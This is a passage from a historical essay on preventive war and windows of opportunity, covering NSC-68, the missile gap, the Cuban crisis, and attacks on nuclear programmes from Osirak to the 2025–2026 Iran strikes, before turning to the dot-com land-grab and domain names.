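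Nitze also saw a window in Washington for raising military spending. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought security would require about $50 billion a year, while the figures in NSC 68 imply that the United States was spending about $15 billion on its forces. He left the $50 billion out of the paper because nobody would have approved a document that contained it. He also kept drafts away from Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, who had promised Truman to hold costs down. When Johnson finally met the drafters on 22 March, he refused to hear their conclusions and stormed out. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later said the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, as *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* in Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. Even so, Truman did not adopt NSC 68 until the Korean War had begun, after which he tripled the defense budget.

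### A wasting asset

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that officials across the American government between 1949 and 1954 saw their atomic lead as an asset that was losing value, and that interest in preventive war went well beyond a few indiscreet officers. He also argues that the military balance affected how boldly Washington acted. In the winter of 1950–51, with Chinese armies in Korea and rearmament barely begun, American leaders feared a general war and avoided widening the one in Korea. By 1953 the new forces were arriving, and officials were prepared to expand the fighting, with atomic weapons if necessary.

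The change in mood is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, finds that the balance favoured the United States throughout the war and did not change fundamentally between 1950 and 1953. The American ability to deliver bombs did improve, through jet bombers, overseas bases and modified aircraft carriers. A new president had also taken office, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had long believed the bomb was useful. Either change could explain some of the boldness, which no one had to act on before the armistice of July 1953.

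Dwight Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war more seriously than he appeared to in public. In September 1953, a month after a Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to Dulles that if the arms race became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The following spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, protested that this went against everything the nation stood for.

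Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In a December 1954 draft policy, the National Security Council (1954) acknowledged that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop Soviet nuclear growth. But it said that starting such a war was "not an acceptable course" for the United States or its main allies, and that they had to reject "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". This rejection became settled policy in January 1955. The planners rejected preventive war even though the same draft predicted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. A later National Security Council policy paper ruled it out in almost the same words, in what the paper called a time of "relative nuclear parity".

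### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs explains the restraint only up to about 1951. By Dingman's figures, the United States had nearly 300 bombs in June 1950 and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets, but none of those aircraft was based abroad. Air force planners thought they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission. Njolstad puts the stockpile at over 1,000 by the end of 1952. Other counts are somewhat lower, but by any of them the shortage was over. By the time the United States was strong enough for a quick victory, however, it was no longer safe from retaliation, because the Soviet Union had bombs of its own and could reach America's allies, if not yet much of America.

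The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle. It could have overrun Western Europe in 1946, 1950 or 1954, and the Harmon committee had found that atomic bombing would not stop it. In a preventive war, the United States would therefore have lost the allies the war was meant to protect. This explanation probably deserves the most weight, because it covers the whole period and comes first among the objections in NSC-68.

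Moral objection is harder to measure. Truman wrote in his memoirs that you don't "prevent" anything by war except peace. Yet he was also willing to consider using the bomb first if the Soviets attacked with conventional forces, so he objected more to starting a war than to using the bomb. Nitze's team treated morality partly as a practical matter, because doubt about the justice of a war would weaken the country fighting it. The taboo did at least limit public advocacy, since officials who favored preventive war had to argue for it in classified memos or, like Anderson, lose their positions.

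Hope in containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system mellowed or decayed, changed what American leaders thought they were losing. They expected to decline in only one respect. NSC-68 put the American economy at $255 billion in 1949 and the Soviet one at about $65 billion. In 1954, planners expected American productive capacity to still be more than double the Soviet Union's in 1959. They also foresaw "mutual deterrence", in which each side would be strongly inhibited from starting a war. A government that expected this had much less reason to gamble than Japan did in 1941, when waiting meant running out of oil.

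Officials in Washington repeatedly considered using the atomic bomb during the Korean War. On the first evening of the war, Truman asked Vandenberg whether American planes could "take out" Soviet bases nearby. Vandenberg said they could, with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting. Two weeks later the head of the CIA proposed asking the United Nations to approve use of the bomb, but Truman declined. The Joint Chiefs set aside their chairman's suggestion to make atomic weapons available to the commander in Korea, partly because they doubted that the bombs would be decisive there. They sent B-29s to Britain instead, as they had during the Berlin blockade.

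### Stalin approves the attack on South Korea

In February 1950 Nitze had warned colleagues that Moscow's new bomb was making it bolder, and he listed the Korean peninsula among the places where it might test American resolve. On 25 June North Korea invaded the South. The attack seemed to prove Nitze right about Soviet aims, but Teaching American History's *NSC 68* notes that Moscow had not ordered it. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had proposed the invasion, but he needed Stalin's permission and Soviet weapons.

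Soviet records that Russia released in the 1990s show that Stalin turned Kim down in March 1949, when American troops were still in the South. They left in June, and Kim asked again. On 24 September the Soviet leadership refused because the North was not ready and a long war would give the Americans an excuse to step in. On 30 January 1950 Stalin cabled his ambassador that the matter needed large preparations and must not be too risky, but that he was ready to help.

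Kim spent most of April in Moscow. Historians know the Soviet party summary of the talks mainly through the work of two Russian scholars, Evgeny Bajanov and Natalia Bajanova, and few others have been able to check the original. According to the summary, Stalin told Kim that the international situation had changed enough to allow a more active policy. His first reason was that the Chinese communists had won their civil war, could now spare troops for Korea, and had signed an alliance with Moscow, while the Americans had not dared to fight for the losing side. He also had reports that the mood in Washington was against intervention, and he thought the Soviet bomb strengthened that mood.

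The order of events suggests that China mattered more than the bomb. The September refusal came almost four weeks after the Soviet test, and Stalin changed his mind four months later, while Mao Zedong was in Moscow negotiating the alliance. The bomb probably helped by making him think that the Americans would stay out, but nothing in the record suggests that he expected it to protect him if they came in. He told Kim that Soviet troops would not fight, and in May he made the attack conditional on Mao's agreement, which left China to deal with the consequences if it went wrong.

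The invasion of South Korea did go wrong, because the Americans intervened within days, and the war lasted three years and ended close to where it had begun. In August 1950 Stalin told the Czechoslovak president that the war usefully tied the Americans down far from Europe. That may have been his plan all along, but it seems more likely that he was making the best of a mistake. The war also persuaded the US government to fund NSC-68, something Nitze had failed to do by himself.

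### The gap that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged that belief. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He liked to say that the country was turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could say that when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev replied that the important thing was that the Americans believed it.

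They did believe it for a while. American intelligence agencies produced joint forecasts, which the CIA has since declassified:

| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | For mid-1961: 50 (army and navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (air force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers already in place |
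| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| *Actual force, autumn 1961* | *4 launchers at Plesetsk, besides test pads* |

The analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried hard. But the first Soviet missile was enormous, needed a huge launch site and took many hours to prepare for firing, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a better design. American spy planes had found no large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. Eisenhower suspected that the gap was a myth but could not say why without revealing the flights.

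The split in the August 1960 estimate followed the services' interests quite closely. The air force, which would operate America's land-based missiles, predicted the largest Soviet force, and the services competing with it for money predicted the smallest. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, said in January 1960 that 300 Soviet missiles could practically wipe out America's nuclear striking force in thirty minutes. Senator Stuart Symington pressed the CIA with higher figures from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, which made the Atlas missile. Nitze had helped to write the 1957 Gaither report, in which an outside panel advised Eisenhower to spend an extra $44 billion over five years on missiles and shelters.

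The people who overestimated Soviet missile forces may have believed their own figures. With so little evidence, an officer could sincerely choose the number that suited his service, and a firm's engineers could judge the Soviets by what they themselves could build. But overestimates brought in contracts and votes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the White House hastily contradicted him. Kennedy's government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the air force had wanted several times as many.

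### Berlin and the satellites

Khrushchev used his imaginary lead mainly over Berlin. In November 1958 he threatened to hand control of the access routes to East Germany unless the Western powers agreed within six months to leave the city. The deadline passed and nothing happened, and he set another when he met Kennedy in June 1961. Yet *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, explains that his government believed it had to avoid nuclear war at all costs. He was relying on the Americans to be even more frightened than he was, and they would not leave. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border and began building the Berlin Wall. This fait accompli halted the flight of East Germans but left Western rights in West Berlin intact.

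By then American satellites were exposing the bluff. In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona programme had dropped a capsule of film, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy flights combined. Over the next year, further satellites photographed the sites where analysts had suspected missile bases, and most of the sites had none. Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supported the photographic evidence, and together they led to the September 1961 estimate.

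On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. The speech cannot have caused Khrushchev to drop his Berlin deadline, because he had done so four days earlier, although he may have guessed by then that the Americans knew of their advantage.

The corrected estimates showed that the United States had a real opportunity to strike first. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, oversaw a study of how a small bomber force might destroy most Soviet long-range weapons on the ground if fighting over Berlin got out of hand. The study was optimistic about achieving surprise, but it could not rule out that a few surviving weapons would kill millions of Americans. Kennedy asked careful questions about the plan and left it as a contingency. The possible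 loss of a few cities was enough to deter him, even though the odds were heavily in his favour.

### From the false gap to Cuba

Khrushchev was now in a worse position than in 1957. His boasts had helped to justify an American build-up that he could not match, and the Americans knew it. In May 1962 he decided to put missiles in Cuba secretly. The plan included 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union already knew how to make in quantity. By October the Soviet Union had roughly 20 to 40 ICBMs that could reach the United States, while the United States had about 180. The Cuban launchers would have at least doubled the Soviet threat at modest cost, whereas building more ICBMs would have taken years.

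Khrushchev said in his memoirs that he put missiles in Cuba mainly to defend the island, and he had reason to worry, since the United States had backed a failed invasion the year before. But he added that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. He probably wanted both. The choice of weapons supports the second motive, because Soviet troops with short-range arms could have made an invasion very dangerous without the expense and provocation of missiles able to reach Washington.

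Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles in November, when they would be ready and the Americans would have to accept them. A spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. After thirteen days of crisis, he agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. He gained these concessions, but he had risked nuclear war to repair a weakness that his own bluff had made worse.

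### Do states use their windows?

Richard Ned Lebow published *Windows of opportunity* (1984) when American politicians were worrying about another supposed Soviet missile advantage, the "window of vulnerability" of the early 1980s. He found little historical support for the fear that a state will attack when the military balance favours it, looking chiefly at Germany before 1914 and the nuclear rivalry of the superpowers. Germany's best chance came in 1905, when Russia had lost a war to Japan and was in revolution, but Germany stayed at peace then and went to war in 1914 with worse odds. The United States never used its great nuclear lead to attack the Soviet Union. Lebow concluded that good odds do not by themselves lead states to war, and that political motives matter more.

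The German case supports Levy's objection that Lebow paid more attention to favourable odds than to fear of decline. In 1905 Russia was weak and Germany had no need to hurry. By 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, considered war unavoidable and thought "the sooner the better".

The objection matters less for the American case. After 1949 the United States had both the favourable balance that interested Lebow and the expected decline that interests Levy, and its planners had named the year of greatest danger in a policy paper, but it did not attack. This is consistent with Levy's theory, which also requires a good chance of winning with acceptable losses, and American planners never found one. A state can therefore see its advantage fading, debate in detail whether to attack, and decide against it because victory would not justify the losses.

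## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes, 1963–2026

American planners rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union mainly because the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. Most states that have since tried to build a nuclear bomb had no such army, and several relied on one or two large plants that an air force could find and hit. Their programmes are the best available evidence of how often states use force to stop a rival's technology.

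### How often states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests were far apart. In 2020 another team re-ran the original code on the original data and reproduced the estimate for past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

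Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the cases one by one and continues past 2000. The table groups the cases by target and leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons.

| Target | Who attacked or planned to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (a plant in Norway) | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Attacked during war |
| China | United States, early 1960s | Not attacked |
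| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Not attacked |
| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | Not attacked |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991–98 | Attacked in war and peace |
| Pakistan | India, 1982–87 | Not attacked |
| India | Pakistan, 1984 | Not attacked |
| Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Attacked during war |
| North Korea | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 | Not attacked |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | Attacked in peacetime |

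By this count, other states attacked four programmes and seriously considered attacking six more. Roughly thirty states have at least explored building nuclear weapons, so about one in eight was attacked before it had a weapon. Most of the bombing happened during wars that started for other reasons. Outside such wars, there were only four attacks before 2025: on Iraq in 1981, 1993 and 1998, and on Syria in 2007. The 1993 and 1998 attacks grew out of the Gulf War.

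The list of abandoned plans is probably incomplete, because governments keep such plans secret. If so, a state that considers an attack is even less likely to carry it out than the table suggests. However, Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, which covers 1942 to 2023, finds that such attacks have become more frequent overall.

It is less clear what stops governments that have already planned an attack. In a 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Yet Indian officials dropped a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because they expected condemnation, and George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb Syria's reactor because he feared "severe blowback". Perhaps a grave threat leads governments to consider an attack, and the likely consequences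 matter mainly in the final decision. There are too few attacks on record to test this well with statistics.

### China, 1963–1969

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His government considered options that included striking China's nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 he asked his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the following month.

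In 1969 the Soviet Union considered its own attack on China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such a strike. He got no encouragement, and the Soviet Union never carried out the strike. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, so an attacker had to consider which weapons might survive.

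Would-be attackers often looked for a partner. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa, and India hoped to raid Kahuta with Israel. Israel approached Iran about Iraq's programme in 1977 and the United States about Syria's in 2007. When they declined, Israel eventually attacked alone, which none of the others did.

### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was responsible for checking that Iraq used it peacefully. Iranian jets slightly damaged the reactor in 1980, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981. Israeli leaders thought they had to act soon, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced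 "three, four, five bombs".

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction until then, and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also poorly suited to making bomb material. After the attack, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and it wasted much effort, but a decade later it was on the threshold of a weapon.

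Israel's attack closed the easier route to a bomb. If Saddam would have sought one in any case, perhaps because of his long war with Iran, the attack may also have delayed him. But Israel had meant to remove the danger, and it was the 1991 Gulf War, which Iraq brought on by invading Kuwait, that interrupted the Iraqi programme.

*Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) argues that a preventive attack can achieve its military aim and still leave the attacker less secure, because the victim becomes more hostile and redoubles its efforts. Silverstone credits the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck with seeing this in 1887. Bismarck agreed with his generals that Germany could beat Russia, but refused to go to war because he expected a victory to turn the rest of Europe against Germany.

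Syria seems not to have followed Iraq's path. After Israel bombed its unfinished reactor in 2007, Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have built another reactor. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, offers a possible explanation. A state with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make its own bomb material can recover faster and has more reason to try. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to confirm it.

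### Stuxnet

Iran was in the more advanced group. At Natanz it had thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or, at higher levels, for bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. American and Israeli agencies almost certainly built it, though neither government has admitted this. The worm let them damage the plant without starting a war, and American officials reportedly hoped it would also persuade Israel to put off an air strike.

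Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and outside analysts think Stuxnet was the likely cause. Iran soon replaced them and its output of enriched uranium kept rising, so Stuxnet probably delayed the programme by months at most. That delay may still have seemed worthwhile for a covert operation that killed nobody and provoked no open retaliation.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025–2026

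Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". Fortune (2025) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, in an early assessment, found the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* recounts that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, claimed they had set it back by years.

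US intelligence agencies' later estimates implied that the attack had delayed Iran by about half a year, closer to the low figure. Before the attack, the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards in nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. One of Trump's stated aims was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). After two months of war the American estimate had not changed. American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and few important nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely reach. The two sides agreed a truce in April and had a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but the war was escalating again by September. That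 month, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly threatened another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, the Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai (2026) puts the delay at three to five years. This may be consistent with the American figure, because the fastest route to a single bomb depends mostly on the uranium Iran still has, whereas rebuilding a whole enrichment industry would take much longer.

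On 1 September 2026 the IAEA said it could not establish the current size, composition or location of that uranium stock, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026). The agency's last estimate, for the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working in June 2025. But Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites for nearly a year and a half.

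Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes how, as of November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The strikes damaged Iran's plants much more than Stuxnet had, but inspectors now know far less about the programme than they did before the war.

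### Why hidden programmes lead to war

That loss of knowledge matters because, as Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014), uncertainty about a rival's efforts is what makes preventive war possible. In the standard account of the commitment problem, the rising state simply grows stronger. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, which a threat of attack can deter.

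The earlier example, in which two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, can show how this works more simply than their model does. The weaker state now decides whether to arm, which reduces its payoff by 0.1. The stronger state decides whether to attack before the new weapons are ready. As before, war today is worth 1.3 to the stronger state and 0.5 to the weaker one. Suppose that under peace the stronger state gets 0.8 of today's prize. Tomorrow it will get 0.6 if the weaker state has not armed, and 0.1 if it has.

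If the stronger state can see whether its rival is arming, it attacks when the rival arms, because peace would then be worth only 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the rival does not arm, peace is worth 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the stronger state leaves it alone. The weaker state can predict this, so the threat of attack keeps it from arming and there is no war. It would get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by arming and fighting, but 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 by staying unarmed.

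If the stronger state cannot see whether the weaker state is arming, the weaker state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Success would bring it 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.0. But if it always armed, the stronger state would always attack, making arming pointless, and if it never armed, the stronger state would never attack, making arming worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is therefore for both to act unpredictably. The weaker state arms with probability 0.2, which leaves the stronger state indifferent between war and peace, and the stronger state attacks with probability 0.8, which leaves the weaker state indifferent about arming.

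Four out of five of these attacks hit a state that was not arming, even though both sides reason correctly. The share would rise to nine out of ten if attacking reduced the stronger state's payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.1, because the weaker state would then arm only one time in ten. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general result, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

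Good intelligence can restore peace even if it is imperfect. In the example, if the stronger state had at least a two-in-three chance of detecting a secret programme, and never raised a false alarm, the other state would no longer benefit from arming and the stronger state would have no reason to attack.

Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States expected a quick victory and thought an Iraqi bomb would be very dangerous, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also could not be sure that Iraq had no programme. Inspectors had been absent from 1998 until late 2002, and Saddam had a record of hiding weapons work and some interest in keeping Iran unsure whether he had such weapons. The lack of firm evidence therefore did little to reassure Washington. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear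 weapons programme in 1991.

The theory explains how a government could knowingly go to war on ambiguous evidence, but it explains less well why the war began in March 2003, when inspectors were back in Iraq and reporting no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government worried mainly about uncertainty had good reason to give them a few more months. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years, and they presented the intelligence as much firmer than it was. Uncertainty may have made the war possible without being the main reason for it.

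### Which programmes states attacked

None of the successful attacks hit a country with nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, and Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona plant after the Osirak raid, but none attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, during the Gulf War, and missed. A strong conventional threat may also deter an attack. In 1994 William Perry, the US defense secretary, favoured bombing North Korea's reactor site because he expected the danger to be greater in two to three years, when the North would be making about a dozen bombs a year. The US government judged that the likely war would be too destructive and made a deal instead. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

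This fits the finding, summarised in *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a rising rival that is still weak in conventional forces, rather than one about to overtake it.

The attackers and their targets were also already enemies. Israel left Algeria's reactors alone, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between them. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, and neither was close to a weapon. Iran had at least six important sites when Fuhrmann wrote, more than a decade before the 2025 strikes. He thought an attack there was much less likely to succeed. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, so having many sites does not reliably prevent an attack, though it does help a programme survive one. A government that fears such an attack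 has good reason to scatter and hide its plants, which also makes its rivals unsure whether it is building a bomb.

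## The rush to claim the internet, 1993–2001

In 1993 the internet was mainly a network for universities and laboratories. That year a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that let ordinary computer users see pictures and text on the same web page. In April 1995 the US government shut down the backbone network it had paid for and left long-distance traffic to private carriers. That August, Netscape, a sixteen-month-old browser company, went public at $28 a share and closed its first day above $58.

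Over the next five years companies raced to claim customers, web addresses, patents and cable routes. This was a land-grab, a rush to claim users, names, rights or resources before rules and market positions settle. Companies that lost risked bankruptcy rather than military attack, but many reasoned like the declining states that Levy and Fearon describe. They thought that if they waited, a rival would take something they could never get back.

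### Why companies hurry

Many companies hurried because they hoped to gain a first-mover advantage. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), which popularized the term, identifies three sources of this advantage. The first company may stay ahead in technology, it may take scarce assets before others can, and its customers may find it hard to switch to a newcomer. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) adds network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it.

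Suppose a seller expects one bid for every thousand people who use an auction site. A site with 100,000 users would bring 100 bids, while a new rival with 10,000 would bring ten. The seller could still choose the larger site even if the rival charged no fees. The larger site's advantage is much smaller if sellers can easily list their goods on both, but few investors in the 1990s thought much about this.

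Capital was also cheap. The Nasdaq share index rose about fivefold from the day of Netscape's share sale to its peak in March 2000. The stock market created its own temporary opportunity, because companies with highly priced shares could use them to buy growth, and nobody knew how long the prices would last.

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, call the prevailing strategy "get big fast". Companies following it spent heavily on advertising and capacity to win customers before their rivals did, and put off making a profit. Goldfarb and colleagues explain how the idea could spread among venture capitalists with almost no evidence that it worked. Investors can see what others fund but not why, and the results take years to appear. After several large investments by others, an investor may sensibly ignore its own doubts and invest too.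 Others then count that investment as further support for the strategy, although it adds no new evidence.

Venture capitalists also took a share of the profits when an investment succeeded and lost little of their own money when it failed, so large bets appealed to them more than to the people whose money they were investing.

Only results could break the pattern, and online shops' results came late. After Christmas 1998, the press and investors judged the shops by customers and revenue, which had beaten expectations. After Christmas 1999, revenue had doubled or tripled again, but hardly any of the shops had made a profit. Share prices began to collapse in March 2000. *From Investor Fantasy to Regulatory Nightmare*, a law review article, similarly traces the investment boom to a misunderstanding of network economics.

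### Reactors at a loss, 1963–1966

American companies had tried a similar land-grab in nuclear power thirty years earlier. By the early 1960s engineers could build nuclear power stations, but electricity companies would not order large ones without a subsidy. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that coal plants cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt of capacity, while the last two subsidised reactors cost their buyers about $180. In December 1963 General Electric (GE) agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. GE used a turnkey contract, under which the builder takes responsibility for the whole plant at a fixed price and pays for any overrun.

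GE was much richer than any of its customers. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes its offer as effectively a loss leader: GE could lose a great deal of money on the first plants and still lead the industry if demand grew. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, sees the programme as a symbol of the company's impatience to make jet engines, computers and reactors profitable. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* reports that manufacturers later acknowledged shading their prices to open the market.

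Manufacturers sold 13 plants on these terms, most at or near the Oyster Creek price, before GE withdrew the offer in June 1966. Total reactor orders rose from 7 in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), which counts 14 turnkey plants, finds that GE and Westinghouse became the industry's leaders but lost heavily on those plants.

The two companies got the position they wanted, but the market was worth less than they had hoped. The reported cost of new plants rose from about $150 per kilowatt around 1970 to $560 in 1976, much faster than inflation. In 1975 and 1976 together, utilities cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered.

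### Washington stands back

Internet companies could move quickly partly because the US government chose to leave them alone. In July 1997 President Bill Clinton published a policy framework, drafted under his adviser Ira Magaziner, based on the principles that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Congress had already freed websites from most liability for what their users posted, through a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 now known as Section 230, and in 1998 it barred new taxes on internet access for three years.

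The rest of the 1996 act was mostly about telephones. It let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets, and it required the old local monopolies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Dozens of new carriers formed to take advantage of this, and many wanted their own cables.

American officials did intervene on trade. In May 1998 they got the members of the World Trade Organization to agree temporarily not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Few governments yet collected such duties, so the agreement was probably easier to reach than it would have been ten years later. American companies led the industry and benefited from having few rules worldwide.

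### Names for whoever asked first

The clearest case of a scarce asset was the domain name, the part of a web address such as example.com, because only one person can hold each name. Under a contract that began in 1993, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, put the Virginia company Network Solutions in charge of names ending in .com, .net and .org. The company gave each name to the first person who asked, without checking whether that person had any right to it. Registration was free until September 1995 and cost $50 a year after that. The number of registered names grew from about 7,500 in 1993 to 120,000 when the fee began, and to over two million three years later.

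Many large companies were slow to notice the value of domain names. In 1994 the journalist Joshua Quittner, working on an article for Wired magazine, tried without success to interest McDonald's in mcdonalds.com, then registered it himself. He gave up the domain when the company donated $3,500 to a Brooklyn school.

Dennis Toeppen of Illinois registered the names of more than a hundred well-known businesses as domain names and asked the camera maker Panavision for $13,000 for panavision.com. Registering a name to sell it to the trademark's owner is called cybersquatting. It worked because a name cost $100 for two years and a lawsuit cost far more, so most companies did better by paying. Panavision sued anyway, and in 1998 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour under a law that protected only famous trademarks from dilution.

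Congress closed this gap in November 1999 with the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act. Trademark owners could now sue anyone who registered a confusingly similar domain name in bad faith to profit from it, and courts could award them between $1,000 and $100,000 per name. A cheaper arbitration system opened the following month. In 2000 its busiest provider, the World Intellectual Property Organization, received more than 1,800 complaints.

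The new rules took most of the profit out of holding other people's trademarks, but anyone could still register ordinary words. One investor bought business.com for $150,000 in the mid-1990s and sold it for $7.5 million in 1999. Owning the registry brought far larger gains. Science Applications International Corporation, a defence contractor, had bought Network Solutions in 1995 for less than $5 million, and in March 2000 the security company VeriSign agreed to buy it for about $21 billion in shares. The early owners did much better than VeriSign, which bought at the peak and wrote off almost $10 billion the next year, mostly because of the purchase.

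### Who controlled the root

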